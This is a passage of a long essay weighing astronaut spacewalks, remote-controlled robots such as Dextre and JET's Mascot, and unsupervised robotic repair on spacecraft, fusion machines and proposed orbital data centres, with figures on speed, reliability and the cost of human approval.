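In July 2010 a pump failed in one of the space station's two external cooling loops, halving the cooling for the American part of the station. If the other pump had failed too, the crew might have had to abandon the station. Astronauts replaced the pump in three spacewalks and restored the station to full operation within 17 days, as Van Cise, Kelly and colleagues describe in *Experiences with Extra-Vehicular Activities in Response to Critical ISS Contingencies*.

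NASA had designed this pump to be replaceable, and planners had worked out the procedure years earlier. But on the first spacewalk a connector leaked ammonia, and the leak became much worse when the crew opened and closed its valve again. They spent the rest of the spacewalk dealing with the leak. Engineers suspected that the stiff, highly pressurized hoses were pushing the connector sideways, so before the next spacewalk controllers lowered the pressure from about 390 to 130 pounds per square inch. The crew then disconnected it on the first try.

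Both the astronauts' reports of how the connector behaved and tests on training equipment on Earth helped engineers find the cause. Van Cise and colleagues doubt that the first spacewalk could have taken place within a week of the failure without the earlier planning. Even with that planning, the rush nearly burned out the staff, and managers dropped the planners' assumption that the crew would work without the station's robotic arm. Astronauts improvising in space rely on a large organization on the ground, which could also support a robot.

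The Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer, a particle detector on the outside of the station, was harder to repair because its designers had not intended anyone to service it. Between November 2019 and January 2020, astronauts made four spacewalks to cut through its cooling tubes and connect new pumps, using tools and procedures that NASA had spent years developing. People can therefore repair hardware that was not built for repair, but this job relied more on long preparation than on quick thinking. As on the Hubble mission, the astronauts took the risk for the sake of science, whereas the 2010 crew were protecting the place where they lived.

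### Whether science and consent can justify the risk

At the shuttle's loss rate, sending seven people to Hubble meant an average of about 0.1 deaths per mission. The National Research Council committee judged that the discoveries no other telescope could make, and the new instruments waiting on the ground, outweighed this danger, though it did not try to quantify the scientific benefit. Engineers can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority on the moral question of whether years of astronomy are worth it.

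The case for sending people also depends on the alternative. According to Space.com's *Study: Hubble Robotic Repair Mission Too Costly*, the Aerospace Corporation estimated the robotic mission would cost $2 billion. For about the same money, NASA could have flown the two new instruments on a new telescope, though problems could have left a two-to-seven-year gap in observations. Seen this way, the crew risked their lives largely to avoid a delay and to keep abilities that a replacement would lack. That is a weaker reason than preventing a permanent loss to astronomy, though it may still be good enough.

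The case for sending people is stronger when they consent to the risk. According to RocketSTEM's *STS-125 Mission*, John Grunsfeld, NASA's chief scientist when the mission was cancelled, argued for servicing Hubble and later flew on the 2009 mission. Nobody was using him for other people's ends without his agreement. Stopping well-informed volunteers from taking a risk for something they care about also has a downside, because it overrides their own view of what is worth doing.

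But consent alone doesn't make a risk reasonable. The ALARP duty still applies when workers volunteer, and they have to know what they are agreeing to. When the committee wrote its report, NASA had not finished its numerical assessment of the risk, so even a well-informed astronaut would have relied on rough judgements.

Pressure can also make consent less free. An astronaut who turns down a flight may wait years for another, and a contractor at a nuclear plant who refuses a job may not get the next one. Consent carries more weight if people can refuse without losing pay or future work. Their consent also doesn't cover everyone at risk, since a returning shuttle flies over people on the ground, and a rescue crew has to decide for itself. If nobody is willing to go, the operator shouldn't send anyone, however valuable the equipment.

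### Where people lose their advantage

Astronauts were better suited to Hubble partly because its designers had built it for them, with doors and connectors that suited a gloved hand. Earlier crews had also practised on it. The committee recommended that the astronauts attach targets and better latches so that a robotic spacecraft could later dock with the telescope and bring it down safely. Putting markers, simple connectors and standard bolts on equipment from the start removes many of the difficulties that counted against the robot in 2005, and some designers have since planned telescopes for robotic servicing.

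Better design helps most with foreseen repairs. The batteries and gyroscopes on Hubble, for example, were wearing out at a fairly predictable rate, and a robot could carry replacements. Better design helps less when something fails in an unexpected place or the fittings themselves are damaged. An operator could therefore estimate the value of human flexibility from how often repairs depart from the plan and how many of those departures a person could fix but a robot couldn't. If one routine battery change in a thousand needs improvisation, sending a person every time exposes people to danger a thousand times for the sake of one repair. It would usually be better to send the robot first and keep a crew in reserve, if the equipment can wait for them.

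The argument for people also depends on how soon they can arrive. On the station, astronauts were working on the failed pump within a week. Astronauts didn't reach Hubble until more than five years after the cancellation. People have no advantage if they arrive after the equipment has failed for good, and on a crewed system the wait could be fatal.

People cannot reach some equipment. No crew can visit a spacecraft in deep space, and the radiation inside some reactor vessels rules out human entry. The shuttle, which carried every repair crew to Hubble, was retired in 2011. A robot may well fail in such places, as one did in the 2026 attempt to rescue the Swift telescope, but the operator's alternative is no repair. If a telescope is certain to stop working without a visit, even a robotic mission with an 80% risk of failure offers a one in five chance of more science without endangering a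 crew.

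## The case for human control from a distance

In 2009, engineers at Goddard, rather than the astronaut at the panel, worked out how to get the handrail off Hubble's spectrograph. A year later, engineers on the ground worked out why the space station's ammonia connector was leaking. If so much of the thinking behind a repair happens elsewhere, the operator may be putting people in danger mainly for their eyes and hands. A robot could supply those while people direct the repair from a safe distance.

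In both cases, though, the engineers relied on what the crew had seen and felt. The argument for remote control therefore depends on how much of that information can reach someone in a control room, and how quickly.

### Dextre replaces a circuit breaker

In August 2011 Dextre replaced a defective part of the space station for the first time. The part was a circuit-breaker box, which controls the flow of electricity through a section of the station's power network. These boxes fail now and then, and replacing one previously took a spacewalk. In *Canada’s Dextre Completes Marathon Week of Robotics Ops on ISS*, Harding describes how controllers on the ground replaced this one.

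Each of Dextre's arms ends in a gripper with jaws, a socket driver, force sensors, a camera and a light. Only one arm can work at a time. Controllers first tried to replace the box in July 2010, but it slid out about 5 centimetres and stuck, because small springs on either side held it more firmly than expected. Nobody had analysed whether a harder pull would damage the box, so the controllers could not try one. Then a cooling pump failed and Dextre had other work to do, so the box stayed in place for another year.

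The second attempt went as follows:

1. In the week of 1 August, Dextre attached a lidded container of spare boxes to a storage platform on its own body. An alignment problem meant that this took two attempts on consecutive days.
2. The next week, controllers practised opening and closing the lid.
3. On 28 August, after a two-week wait for a software update, Dextre opened the lid, and each arm picked up a tool that fits the small grip fixture on the boxes. One arm took hold of a new box, although a motor stalled once in the process.
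4. On 29 August that arm pulled the new box out of the container. The other arm undid the single bolt that held the failed box and wiggled it past the springs, following a new procedure.
5. Dextre rolled its body through 180 degrees, which brought the new box opposite the empty slot and the old box opposite the container. It put both away, and controllers switched on the new box, which worked.
6. The day after, Dextre closed the lid.

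The part suited a robot. It had one bolt and a fixture that Dextre's tool could grip, came straight out of its holder, and carried no power during the work. The spare sat in the same kind of holder inside the container, so controllers could use the same movements at both ends of the job. The station could also do without the box for more than a year, whereas the 2010 pump failure left no such margin. Dextre's success is therefore good evidence that remote control can replace a spacewalk for a foreseen repair that can wait, but it provides little evidence about urgent ones.

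In the failed first attempt, Dextre was strong enough and its controllers had the necessary judgement, but they didn't know how much force the box could stand. A spacewalker would probably have jiggled the box without first asking what the limit was.

### What Dextre does and what astronauts still do

*From Past to Future* (Shepherdson and Prosser, 2025) reports that Dextre and Canadarm2, the station's 17-metre arm, had together carried out more than 2,300 operations by the end of 2024. Shepherdson and Prosser both work for MDA Space, which built Dextre. They count operations by start date, so the total is a better measure of how many days the robots worked than of how many repairs they finished.

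Their yearly averages allow a rough test of whether Dextre has kept astronauts inside. Between Canadarm2's arrival in 2001 and Dextre's in 2008, the robots averaged about 48 operations a year without spacewalkers, and astronauts made 11.4 spacewalks a year. Since then, the averages have been about 109 operations and 9.8 spacewalks. Shepherdson and Prosser credit the robots with the fall in spacewalks, but astronauts also had less to do outside once the station was built. Spacewalks fell by only 1.6 a year, while robotic operations rose by about 61. Most of the extra robotic work, such as moving cargo and experiments, probably would never have justified a spacewalk.

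Spacewalks with help from the station's robots became slightly more common after Dextre arrived, rising from 6.8 to 7.4 a year. Astronauts stand on the end of Canadarm2, for example, to reach solar arrays that need repair. They also still work on hardware that wasn't designed for robots to service, such as the cooling system of the Alpha Magnetic Spectrometer. In July 2011 a spacewalker installed an experiment on Dextre's storage platform.

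Controlling Dextre from the ground also gives the crew more time for research. When the crew operates the station's robots from inside, the work usually takes two astronauts.

### Signal delay

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so an operator on Earth who sends a command to a satellite in geostationary orbit waits at least 0.24 seconds to see its effect. For the Moon, the minimum is 2.56 seconds. Relays and processing add to these delays. Hubble orbits only a few hundred kilometres up, yet the planners of its robotic repair expected delays of up to two seconds.

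In 1965 William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, published an experiment on how people operate a mechanical arm with delays of a second or more. The operators made a short movement, stopped until they could see the result, and then made the next one. This "move and wait" strategy let them work accurately, but each movement added at least one full delay to the task.

Waiting for signals would add about two minutes to a job of 50 movements on the Moon. On Mars, where Shepherdson and Prosser give a delay of up to 22 minutes each way, it would add up to about 37 hours. Delay also makes touch feedback less useful, because the operator feels a collision only after the arm has been pressing on something for a while.

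The usual remedy for the signal delay is supervised autonomy, in which the operator assigns whole tasks, such as "undo this bolt", instead of single movements. This saves time because the operator waits only once per bolt, but they can exercise judgement only between instructions. If a thread starts to strip halfway through, the robot has to detect the problem itself or carry on until its data reaches Earth and a reply comes back.

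### Remote repairs inside a fusion machine

Operators of the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion machine in England, worked from a control room close enough that delay was negligible, so JET is a good case for studying the other drawbacks of distance.

In late 1997, experiments with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, left the inside of JET's vessel highly radioactive. *Experiences from the First Ever Remote Handling Operations at JET* (Rolfe, 1999) reports that a person working there would have received a full year's permitted dose within an hour. People could have gone back in after about a year, but the research programme needed a new divertor, the channel that removes impurities from the hot gas, in early 1998. Operators replaced the old one entirely by remote control, taking out 144 modules and installing 192.

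A 10-metre boom carried a two-armed robot called Mascot around the vessel. An operator in the control room moved a matching pair of mechanical arms, and Mascot copied the movements. Motors in these arms reproduced the forces on Mascot, so the operator could feel when a part caught.

JET's staff had done many of the same jobs by hand in earlier years, which allowed Rolfe to compare the two:

| Task | Remote | By hand | Time taken remotely, as a multiple of time by hand |
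|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the whole vessel | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2.0 |
| Surveying the divertor in three dimensions | 32 hours | 20 hours (estimate) | 1.6 |
| Replacing small electrical sockets | 4 an hour | 8 an hour (estimate) | 2.0 |
| Handling inner wall tiles | 2.1 an hour | 5 an hour | 2.4 |

The manual rate for tiles is for one team, and JET usually had two at work, so the real gap was probably closer to five to one. Operators using the robot installed 0.55 new divertor modules an hour, against 0.38 for one team working by hand on the previous divertor. But the new modules had a different design, and two teams working by hand would have been faster than the robot.

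In 1998 these differences hardly mattered. At 0.38 modules an hour, a team would have needed about 380 hours to install 144 modules. If nobody could stay in the vessel for more than an hour, the job would have taken at least 380 people. JET's real alternative was to wait a year. But on a crewed system that was losing its cooling, taking two to five times as long could itself be a serious danger.

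At JET, radiation outside the vessel was low enough for people to do 95% of the work there by hand. JET also provided pressurized suits for anyone who had to enter the boom's enclosure to repair it. Two boom failures significantly delayed the work during the shutdown.

### Repairs that nobody had planned

The best argument for keeping a person in control at JET comes from a waveguide (a metal pipe for microwaves) that would not come loose and trapped one of the modules that had to come out. Operators had tried to undo its bolt with nearly enough force to break it. In three days, engineers prepared two levers, a pair of electric shears and a borescope (a thin camera for looking into narrow gaps). The operators used the borescope and saw that a bent bracket was straining the waveguide. They relieved the strain with a lever and then undid the bolt, without needing the shears. The shutdown lost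 one day to the work inside the vessel.

Later, dust covered two small windows 1.75 metres below the divertor, behind a slot 12 millimetres wide. Engineers built a vacuum nozzle 11 millimetres across, and the operators cleaned the windows in one shift. The operators had rehearsed the planned tasks on a full-scale model, but they could not do so in either of these cases.

Pick (1999), in *The Remote Exchange of the JET Divertor*, concluded that with a more robotic approach, most of the unplanned tasks "could not even have been contemplated". Pick was writing for the team that had chosen manual control, and about the robots of the 1990s, which could do little beyond their programs. Newer software might change the comparison. Even so, the operators were able to form a theory about the stuck waveguide, look for evidence and try a gentler remedy before a drastic one. JET kept its remote handling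 system, and World Nuclear News' *Remote handling upgrades to aid decommissioning of JET* reports that operators will use it to remove more than 4,000 tiles and other components as they take the machine apart.

### Why remote work is slow

In a later job at JET in 2011, three operators installed 50 tile carriers, the metal supports for protective tiles, on two beams inside the vessel. *Task Analysis of Human-in-the-Loop Tele-Operated Maintenance* (Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues, 2014) reports that each carrier took between 11 and 63 minutes, although the task was nearly the same every time. The most experienced operator averaged 18.9 minutes per carrier and the least experienced averaged 38.7.

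Some of the longest delays came from not knowing what was wrong. One carrier kept hitting something, and it took 66 minutes to discover a scrap of old weld metal outside the camera's view. Another would not fit because someone had put two locating pins in the wrong order, which took an hour to find and correct. A person on site might have spotted either fault in moments.

Boessenkool and colleagues later surveyed three operators, including two who had installed these carriers. The operators were fairly satisfied with Mascot's sense of touch. They rated better camera views as one of the most promising improvements, because a natural view of the work was often impossible or slow to set up. The sample is small, but these three were JET's only official operators at the time, and the hour lost to the weld metal supports their view.

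Boessenkool, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Where to improve in human-in-the-loop tele-operated maintenance*, used the video recordings to time the stage of the same job in which the operator places and fastens the carrier. Unplanned actions, such as extra inspections and repeated attempts, took up 30% of the time. The two longest interruptions, of 28 and 13 minutes, occurred where only a small adjustment was needed, but the operator first had to work out which one.

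Skill is the other constraint. Few people have the spatial ability and coordination for the work, and an operator may need up to 24 months of experience inside JET to reach expert level. A plant that relies on remote control for safety-critical repairs therefore depends on a few people, one of whom must be available when something breaks.

### Handing over control one step at a time

Engineers have tried to reduce this burden by giving software some of the operator's work. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a robot arm tightens the bolt on a clamp that joins two pipes. The arm approaches, identifies the bolt, fits its socket over the bolt head, tightens, turns back slightly to release itself, and withdraws. After each of these six steps, the robot waits for the operator to approve the result, repeat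 the step or take over.

Within a step, either the robot acts and the operator supervises, or the operator steers the arm through a handle that transmits force. This makes it clear who is in charge at any moment, but an operator who wants to correct the angle of the socket by a degree has to stop the robot and take over completely. This handover took 3 to 10 seconds in the tests.

Pagliara and colleagues tested three faults. In the first, the socket and bolt were misaligned. With software that let the arm give way when it met resistance, the peak force averaged 50 newtons across 20 attempts. With a rigid arm, it averaged 163 newtons, and the safety stop triggered on all 20 attempts.

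For the second fault, the experimenters gave the robot a position for the bolt that was about 4 centimetres off. They assumed that the operator had missed the error when approving the position and would notice it on camera only as the arm moved in. The operator then stopped the robot and fitted the socket using manual control. This shows that a person can recover from such an error after noticing it, but the test did not measure how often people would notice.

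The third fault was a broken bolt driver, so the operator had to tighten the bolt by turning the whole arm. This worked in 19 of 20 attempts. In the other attempt, the arm hit itself and the operator did not notice, although the screen showed the arm's position.

These results are encouraging but narrow. One experienced operator did all the manual work, and 19 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%. The experimenters emulated the vision system by giving the robot the bolt's position. The signal delay was about a thousandth of a second, so the sense of touch would need extra software to work over the longer delay between Earth and orbit. The operator judged each step by the torque reading and the camera, but a joint could pass both checks and still leak, which would be a latent fault.

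Even so, the division of labour addresses the slowness that JET's operators faced, because the robot does the routine part at its own speed and the person spends time mainly on the exceptions. Pagliara and colleagues suggest that one operator could in principle look after several robots. That would be hard if each robot had to wait for approval after every step, and harder if repairs were very frequent.

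### Software that changes the operator's commands

RAICo, a British collaboration on robotics and AI for nuclear clean-up, has tested a system in which a person steers the robot throughout, but software can alter commands before they reach it. The system uses a digital twin, a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. Salivio (2026), in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, reports that the software can interpret what the operator probably intends, stop an arm from moving too close to a wall, and prevent it from letting go of an object at the wrong moment.

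RAICo's main aim is to let more people operate robots. AWE Nuclear Security Technologies, one of the organizations assessing the system, hopes to expand its use of robots without depending on a small pool of specialists. Given JET's experience, this is a sensible goal. JET's operators also liked the idea of artificial forces that would keep the robot away from fragile components.

The software may override a correct command. JET's stuck waveguide was 40 millimetres from its expected position, so a model based on the design drawings would have shown it in the wrong place. The operator then pushed against it on purpose, and software designed to prevent collisions could easily have blocked the only movement that would free the bolt. The model would also have missed the scrap of weld metal, showing empty space where there was an obstacle. Such software is least reliable when the equipment no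 longer matches its design, which is also when a human operator is most valuable.

Robert Howell, who leads RAICo's work on advanced robot control, says the software assists operators by "designing out risk of human error". This is a reason to expect fewer bad commands, but it does not answer the objection that the software could mistake good commands for bad ones. Salivio gives no trial results and does not report whether an operator can overrule the software.

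A better defence would be that some filtering is unavoidable. The bolting system of Pagliara and colleagues, which supposedly gives the operator full control, also smooths out the operator's hand tremor and discards any target too far from the arm's present position. Few people would object to either. It matters more whether the operator can tell that the software has intervened. If the arm doesn't move at all, the operator knows at once and can look for the reason, but if it moves slightly differently than commanded, the operator may wrongly conclude, for example, that a part is stuck when the software is restricting the arm.

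RAICo could answer most of the objection by displaying every altered command and letting the operator switch the filter off for a single step. But it takes skill to know when the software is wrong, and a novice could turn off the protection when it was most needed. The override would probably have to be limited to experienced operators, so a plant could employ more people for routine work but would still need a few specialists for repairs that go wrong.

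## The case for unsupervised robots on proven tasks

Remote control requires a person who is in contact with the robot and free to attend to it. Supporters of unsupervised robots argue that some repairs are too distant, urgent or numerous for a person to supervise, so requiring human approval will leave equipment broken. They make this argument only for tasks that robots have already proved they can do.

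Spacecraft already lose a lot of time waiting for people. After a serious fault, a spacecraft usually enters safe mode, turning off everything it does not need to survive and waiting for instructions. According to *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020), these waits take up at least 4% of normal operations, or about two weeks a year. Software that diagnosed faults on board and restored some functions by itself might avoid about half of that loss.

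Some faults might be too urgent to wait. *Robots to help with human habitation in space* (Burrows, 2024) quotes Harvard roboticist Justin Werfel, who asks what would happen if a meteorite pierced a habitat between missions, with no crew there to fix it. Even a crew on board might be busy with other emergencies.

Radiation and heat are a weaker reason to do without supervision, because people can control robots from a distance. Patterson, Cohen and colleagues write in *Training Autonomous Robotic Tasks Through the Use of Machine Learning* (2026) that several planned nuclear reactors will need autonomous maintenance because people cannot work close to them. But people could not work inside JET's vessel in 1998 either, and they replaced its divertor by remote control.

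### Switching to a spare

Spacecraft have long dealt with some faults without human approval. On 4 July 2015, ten days before the New Horizons probe reached Pluto, controllers lost contact with it for 81 minutes. NASA reported that the autopilot had detected a problem, switched from the main computer to the backup, put the probe in safe mode and ordered the backup to contact Earth. A radio signal took nine hours to make the round trip, as IBTimes UK noted, so nobody could have approved the switch in time to help.

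Engineers call this process fault detection, isolation and recovery. The software first detects a fault, for example when a reading leaves its normal range. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (2007) describes how the probe's power unit monitors the main computer's activity and switches to the other computer if it stops. Isolation means cutting off the suspect unit so it cannot harm the rest.

The software has very few options for recovery. *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) lists restarting a unit, switching to a spare and entering safe mode. In its satellite example, the software may either restart a control unit or switch to the spare after a minor error, but it must switch after a severe one. If the spare also malfunctions, the satellite enters safe mode, which gives people on the ground as much time as possible to find the cause.

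This short list is one reason switching is easier to trust than physical repair. Engineers know in advance what state each action should leave the spacecraft in, and they can test the logic by introducing artificial faults, alone and in combination, as the NASA Office of Logic Design recommends. A robot arm can approach a bolt from countless slightly different angles and with different forces, so no test can cover every case.

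Switching to a backup can work even when the software misdiagnoses the fault or doesn't diagnose it at all. *New Horizons "back in action" after safe mode event* (Lakdawalla, 2015) explains that the probe's main computer was not broken but overloaded by two demanding jobs at once. The switch still protected the probe. A robot that misdiagnoses a leak, however, will replace the wrong valve and may damage a good one in the process. Controllers can usually reverse a switch, but a robot cannot undo the damage to a screw it has stripped.

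Even so, switching has its own difficulties. Space shuttle engineers wanted software that caught every faulty signal and never raised a false alarm, aims that the NASA Office of Logic Design describes as contradictory. With complex faults, the software may not be able to tell which unit has failed. According to *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019), it then reconfigures the whole spacecraft, often putting it out of use for several hours to several days.

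People also do much of the recovery. They took three days to return New Horizons to work, and the mission lost thirty observations, according to the Vatican Observatory's *new horizons pluto mission recovered from anomaly*. When a unit really has failed, switching to the spare uses it up, so the next failure may have no remedy unless someone or something replaces the failed unit.

### Four hundred replacements a year

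*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for letting robots replace parts. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, models proposed data centres made up of satellites that run computers on solar power. The smallest version supplies one megawatt of computing from ten satellites, with an eleventh in reserve. The ten contain 200 replaceable 5-kilowatt computer cartridges.

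Turyshev assumes a failure rate and a replacement age for every type of part. For example, each cartridge fails 0.12 times a year on average, so 200 cartridges would have 24 failures a year. Operators would also replace every cartridge after four years because newer chips would be better, adding 50 planned replacements a year. Across all parts, the total is about 70 failures and 323 to 349 planned replacements, or 393 to 419 standard operations, for each megawatt-year (one megawatt of computing supplied for a year).

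He asks that no more than about 1 in 1,000 of these operations need outside recovery, with 1 in 10,000 as the goal. Outside recovery means help from a visiting robotic spacecraft or a crew after the local robots have retried, changed tools and let another robot try. Robots could therefore fail much more often on their first attempt. With 400 operations per megawatt-year, the number of calls for outside help would be:

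| Size | Operations a year | If 1 in 100 needs help | If 1 in 1,000 does | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 400 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 100 megawatts | 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 4 |

At one megawatt, a robot fleet that just met the limit would need help about once every two and a half years. At 100 megawatts, the same robots would need it about every nine days, so Turyshev wants the stricter rate there unless visiting crews or robots regularly clear the backlog. He sets a separate limit for operations that nobody can ever complete. Keeping the chance of any such failure below 5% over 12 years at one megawatt requires that fewer than about 1 in 93,000 operations fail this way, assuming failures are independent.

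These are requirements from a model, and no robot has been shown to meet them. Turyshev describes his inputs as design allocations, not flight statistics. He sees a high likelihood that first-generation robots will exceed the 1 in 1,000 limit unless designers take steps to prevent it. On the usual 1-to-9 scale of technological readiness, he puts remote-controlled robots in space at 7 to 9, but machinery that could repeatedly swap cartridges autonomously at only 3 to 4.

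The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much recovery work an operator could handle, since nobody lives in the data centre. A failed swap there would normally reduce computing capacity. On a crewed system, the acceptable rate would depend on how a bad repair could harm the people inside, and might have to be far lower.

### Whether people could approve them all

At one megawatt, the robots would do about one operation a day, which one person could easily approve. At 100 megawatts, they would do about 110 a day. Turyshev's procedure for replacing a cartridge has ten steps. If every operation had ten steps and each step needed approval, someone would have to approve a step every 79 seconds, day and night.

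Watching the robots continuously would take more people. Turyshev estimates 560 to 700 hours of robot work per megawatt-year, or 56,000 to 70,000 hours a year at 100 megawatts. If each person worked 1,700 hours a year and watched one robot at a time, the operator would need 33 to 41 people. That is expensive but possible. The argument from numbers is mainly about cost, and about whether someone who approves a step every 79 seconds would really check it. More than four-fifths of the operations are planned replacements, which operators can schedule for when people are available.

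Urgency is a stronger argument for automatic switching than for unsupervised repair. Without cooling, a cartridge heats up by about 0.4°C a second and uses up a 25-degree safety margin in about a minute. Software has to cut its power within seconds, but the physical replacement can wait. If a whole satellite fails and the reserve takes over within a day, Turyshev accepts that the repair may take weeks. A spare that can take over automatically also gives a person time to approve the repair. The case for unsupervised repair is stronger where no spare exists and nobody can isolate the damage, such as a hole in a habitat's only pressurized room.

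Turyshev himself keeps people in charge of much of the work. Robots would do high-volume replacement autonomously once someone had approved a task plan, but people would teleoperate them for novel mechanical work, with software to limit forces and prevent collisions. He also assigns pumps and valves to teleoperated robots, so a person would control the robot repairing a leaking coolant valve. For unknown leaks and stuck connectors, he would use several robots with special tools, and astronauts if the robots failed. He considers fully autonomous structural repair speculative.

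His phrase about approving a plan could mean that a person approves a plan before each job starts, or that a person approves a single plan for all cartridges of the same type and each later replacement is unsupervised. Only the second arrangement would save much human attention at 100 megawatts.

### Designing equipment for robots

Autonomous replacement is plausible in Turyshev's model largely because the equipment is suited to it. Each module has marks that a robot can read and guides that steer it into position. The robot grips the module before releasing any connectors, and a sensor checks whether the latch has closed. If the first release jams, a second one still works. Turyshev wants engineers to test these parts together, because a connector that passes its own test may still fail when a stiff cable pulls on it. Stiff hoses may have caused the space station's ammonia leak in 2010 in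 much the same way.

This design adds about 5 tonnes to a 49-tonne data centre in Turyshev's middle case, but it lets the operator replace old computers without throwing away the solar panels and radiators. Replacing whole satellites every four years would take 12.5 tonnes of new hardware per megawatt-year, compared with 1.25 tonnes for replacing only the cartridges.

Standard parts especially help autonomous robots because they turn many different jobs into one repeated job, so each successful swap is evidence that the next will succeed. A robot that makes 200 different repairs once each has no comparable record on any of them.

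NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory illustrates both the benefits and the drawbacks of this approach. It is a large space telescope that would look for signs of life on planets around other stars. The US Congress requires large space telescopes to be serviceable as far as practicable, according to *The LUVOIR Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2019), a study of an earlier telescope concept. The observatory is still at an early stage, and *Habitable Worlds Observatory's Concept and Technology Maturation* (2026) includes two concepts for servicing it.

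*Early Architecture Concepts for the Habitable Worlds Observatory* (2026) explains what robotic access would demand:

- The solar array and radiator shades may need motorized hinges so that they can move out of a robot's way. A telescope that nobody serviced could use springs that open them once.
- Latches would let a robot remove an instrument, but they make the structure's movements less predictable. Parts of the telescope must stay still to within picometres (trillionths of a metre), so the latches have to clamp the instruments firmly.
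- A robot would have to disconnect and reconnect the straps that carry heat away from cold instruments. The extra joints make cooling less effective.

Designers therefore have to give up some stability and cooling performance, or work harder to preserve them, to make repairs easier. The observatory supports the case for using robots more than the case for leaving them unsupervised. *The Habitable Exoplanet Observatory (HabEx) Mission Concept Study Final Report* (2020), which describes another earlier concept, suggested servicing at intervals of under ten years. If the new telescope were serviced that rarely, its robots would rarely repeat a task, and people would have plenty of time to plan and supervise each job.

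### The inspection robot at JET

Robots have already done inspection work for weeks with little supervision. In early 2024, the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and the Oxford Robotics Institute tested the four-legged robot Spot for 35 days in JET's torus hall, the room around the fusion machine. *AutoInspect* (Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, 2024) describes how people first steered the robot around the hall so that its software could build a map, then chose seven inspection points. Twice a day, the robot walked to these points by itself, took pictures and measured temperature, humidity and gamma radiation. If something blocked its path, the software could find another route.

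The robot walked 15 kilometres over 81 missions, and people intervened 16 times. Ten interventions were minor, one was more serious, and five involved restarting all the software or the hardware. The restarts were due to a bug that sometimes shut everything down when operators reconnected to the system, not to the robot's navigation.

Staniaszek and colleagues calculate an average of 140 hours between the six interventions that were not minor, but this includes the time the robot spent waiting between missions. It spent only 19.5 hours on missions, an average of 3.25 hours per such intervention.

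UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* presents the trial as proof that an autonomous robot can do part of a fusion facility's maintenance. That is fair if inspection counts as maintenance, but the robot repaired nothing. It did not isolate equipment, open a cover or turn a bolt. It could retake a blurred picture a few hours later, whereas a robot that damages a bolt's thread makes the repair harder.

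In an earlier trial at a test facility, 57 of 730 inspection actions failed. That failure rate is tolerable for inspection but may not be for repair.

Software is beginning to interpret more of the data that inspection robots collect. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) explains that conventional inspection robots record data for people to examine. Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, now uses a Google AI model to read gauges. A future robot could respond to an abnormal reading by looking from another angle, checking the related valve and sending a report. It would then do some of the diagnosis as well as the detection, but someone would still have to fix the valve.

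### Faults nobody foresaw

Equipment also breaks in ways that its designers did not foresee, as when a bent bracket trapped a module at JET. Supporters can reply that in such cases an unsupervised robot only has to detect that the job no longer matches the plan, stop safely and leave the rest to people. In Turyshev's procedure, a failed step must leave the cartridge firmly held and electrically safe.

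The 1 in 1,000 limit already allows for some of these cases. At 100 megawatts, the 40 calls for help a year would take about 480 hours of human work, using Turyshev's middle estimate of 12 hours per call. Turyshev estimates that a permanent crew of four to six technicians would cost $500 million to $1.5 billion a year (Tomaswick, 2026, *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*), so occasional visits would make more sense at that size.

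This reply is convincing only if the robot can tell that something is wrong. Turyshev's one-megawatt data centre would have about 100,000 sensor channels, and software checking each one every second would make 8.64 billion checks a day. Limiting false alarms to one every ten days would mean no more than one per 86 billion checks, and thresholds that strict can miss faults that develop slowly. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, engineers cannot detect or isolate every catastrophic fault in time. A robot could likewise complete a bad repair, pass its own tests and leave a hidden fault that nobody has reason to look for.

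An unforeseen fault may also affect many robots at once. The NASA handbook warns that similar backups may not help when a system fails because of conditions nobody anticipated. If every robot runs the same software, a second robot may repeat the first one's mistake, and at 110 operations a day the fleet could repeat it many times before anyone noticed. Turyshev recommends using different controllers in different robots and trying each software update on a small part of the data centre first. These precautions limit the damage even if nobody predicted the fault.

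Stopping and waiting for help is reasonable for a robot in an uncrewed data centre with a reserve satellite. In a habitat that is losing air, a robot that stops halfway through the repair may leave the crew with no time to finish it. Such emergencies leave little time for a rescue, although supporters cite them because they also leave no time to wait for approval. A robot in a habitat would need to be much more reliable than one in a data centre, or the crew would need another way to survive its failure, such as a compartment they can seal.

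## How reliably robots carry out repairs

The case for unsupervised robots rests on their record, which depends on what their testers counted as failure. A repair can go wrong in four ways:

- The robot does not finish. Its arm may be unable to reach the valve, for example, or it may lose its grip and run out of time.
- The robot damages the equipment, perhaps by stripping a thread or cracking a connector.
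- The robot leaves a latent fault, such as a plug that looks secure but works loose a week later.
- The robot acts beyond the authorised task. It might close the valve it was supposed to close and then close the one next to it.

Published success rates almost always count unfinished jobs as failures. They count damage only if it stops the job or someone inspects the equipment afterwards, and latent faults only if someone tests the repaired part hard enough to expose them. They rarely count actions outside the task, because a typical test bench holds nothing else for the robot to interfere with. A robot that succeeds in 95% of trials could therefore be more dangerous than one that succeeds in 80% but always stops safely when it fails.

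### Tests on cables, nuts and valves

At the 2015 finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition for disaster-response robots, several humanoids fell over while attempting tasks such as opening a door. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but most recent tests still cover only one short task in a laboratory.

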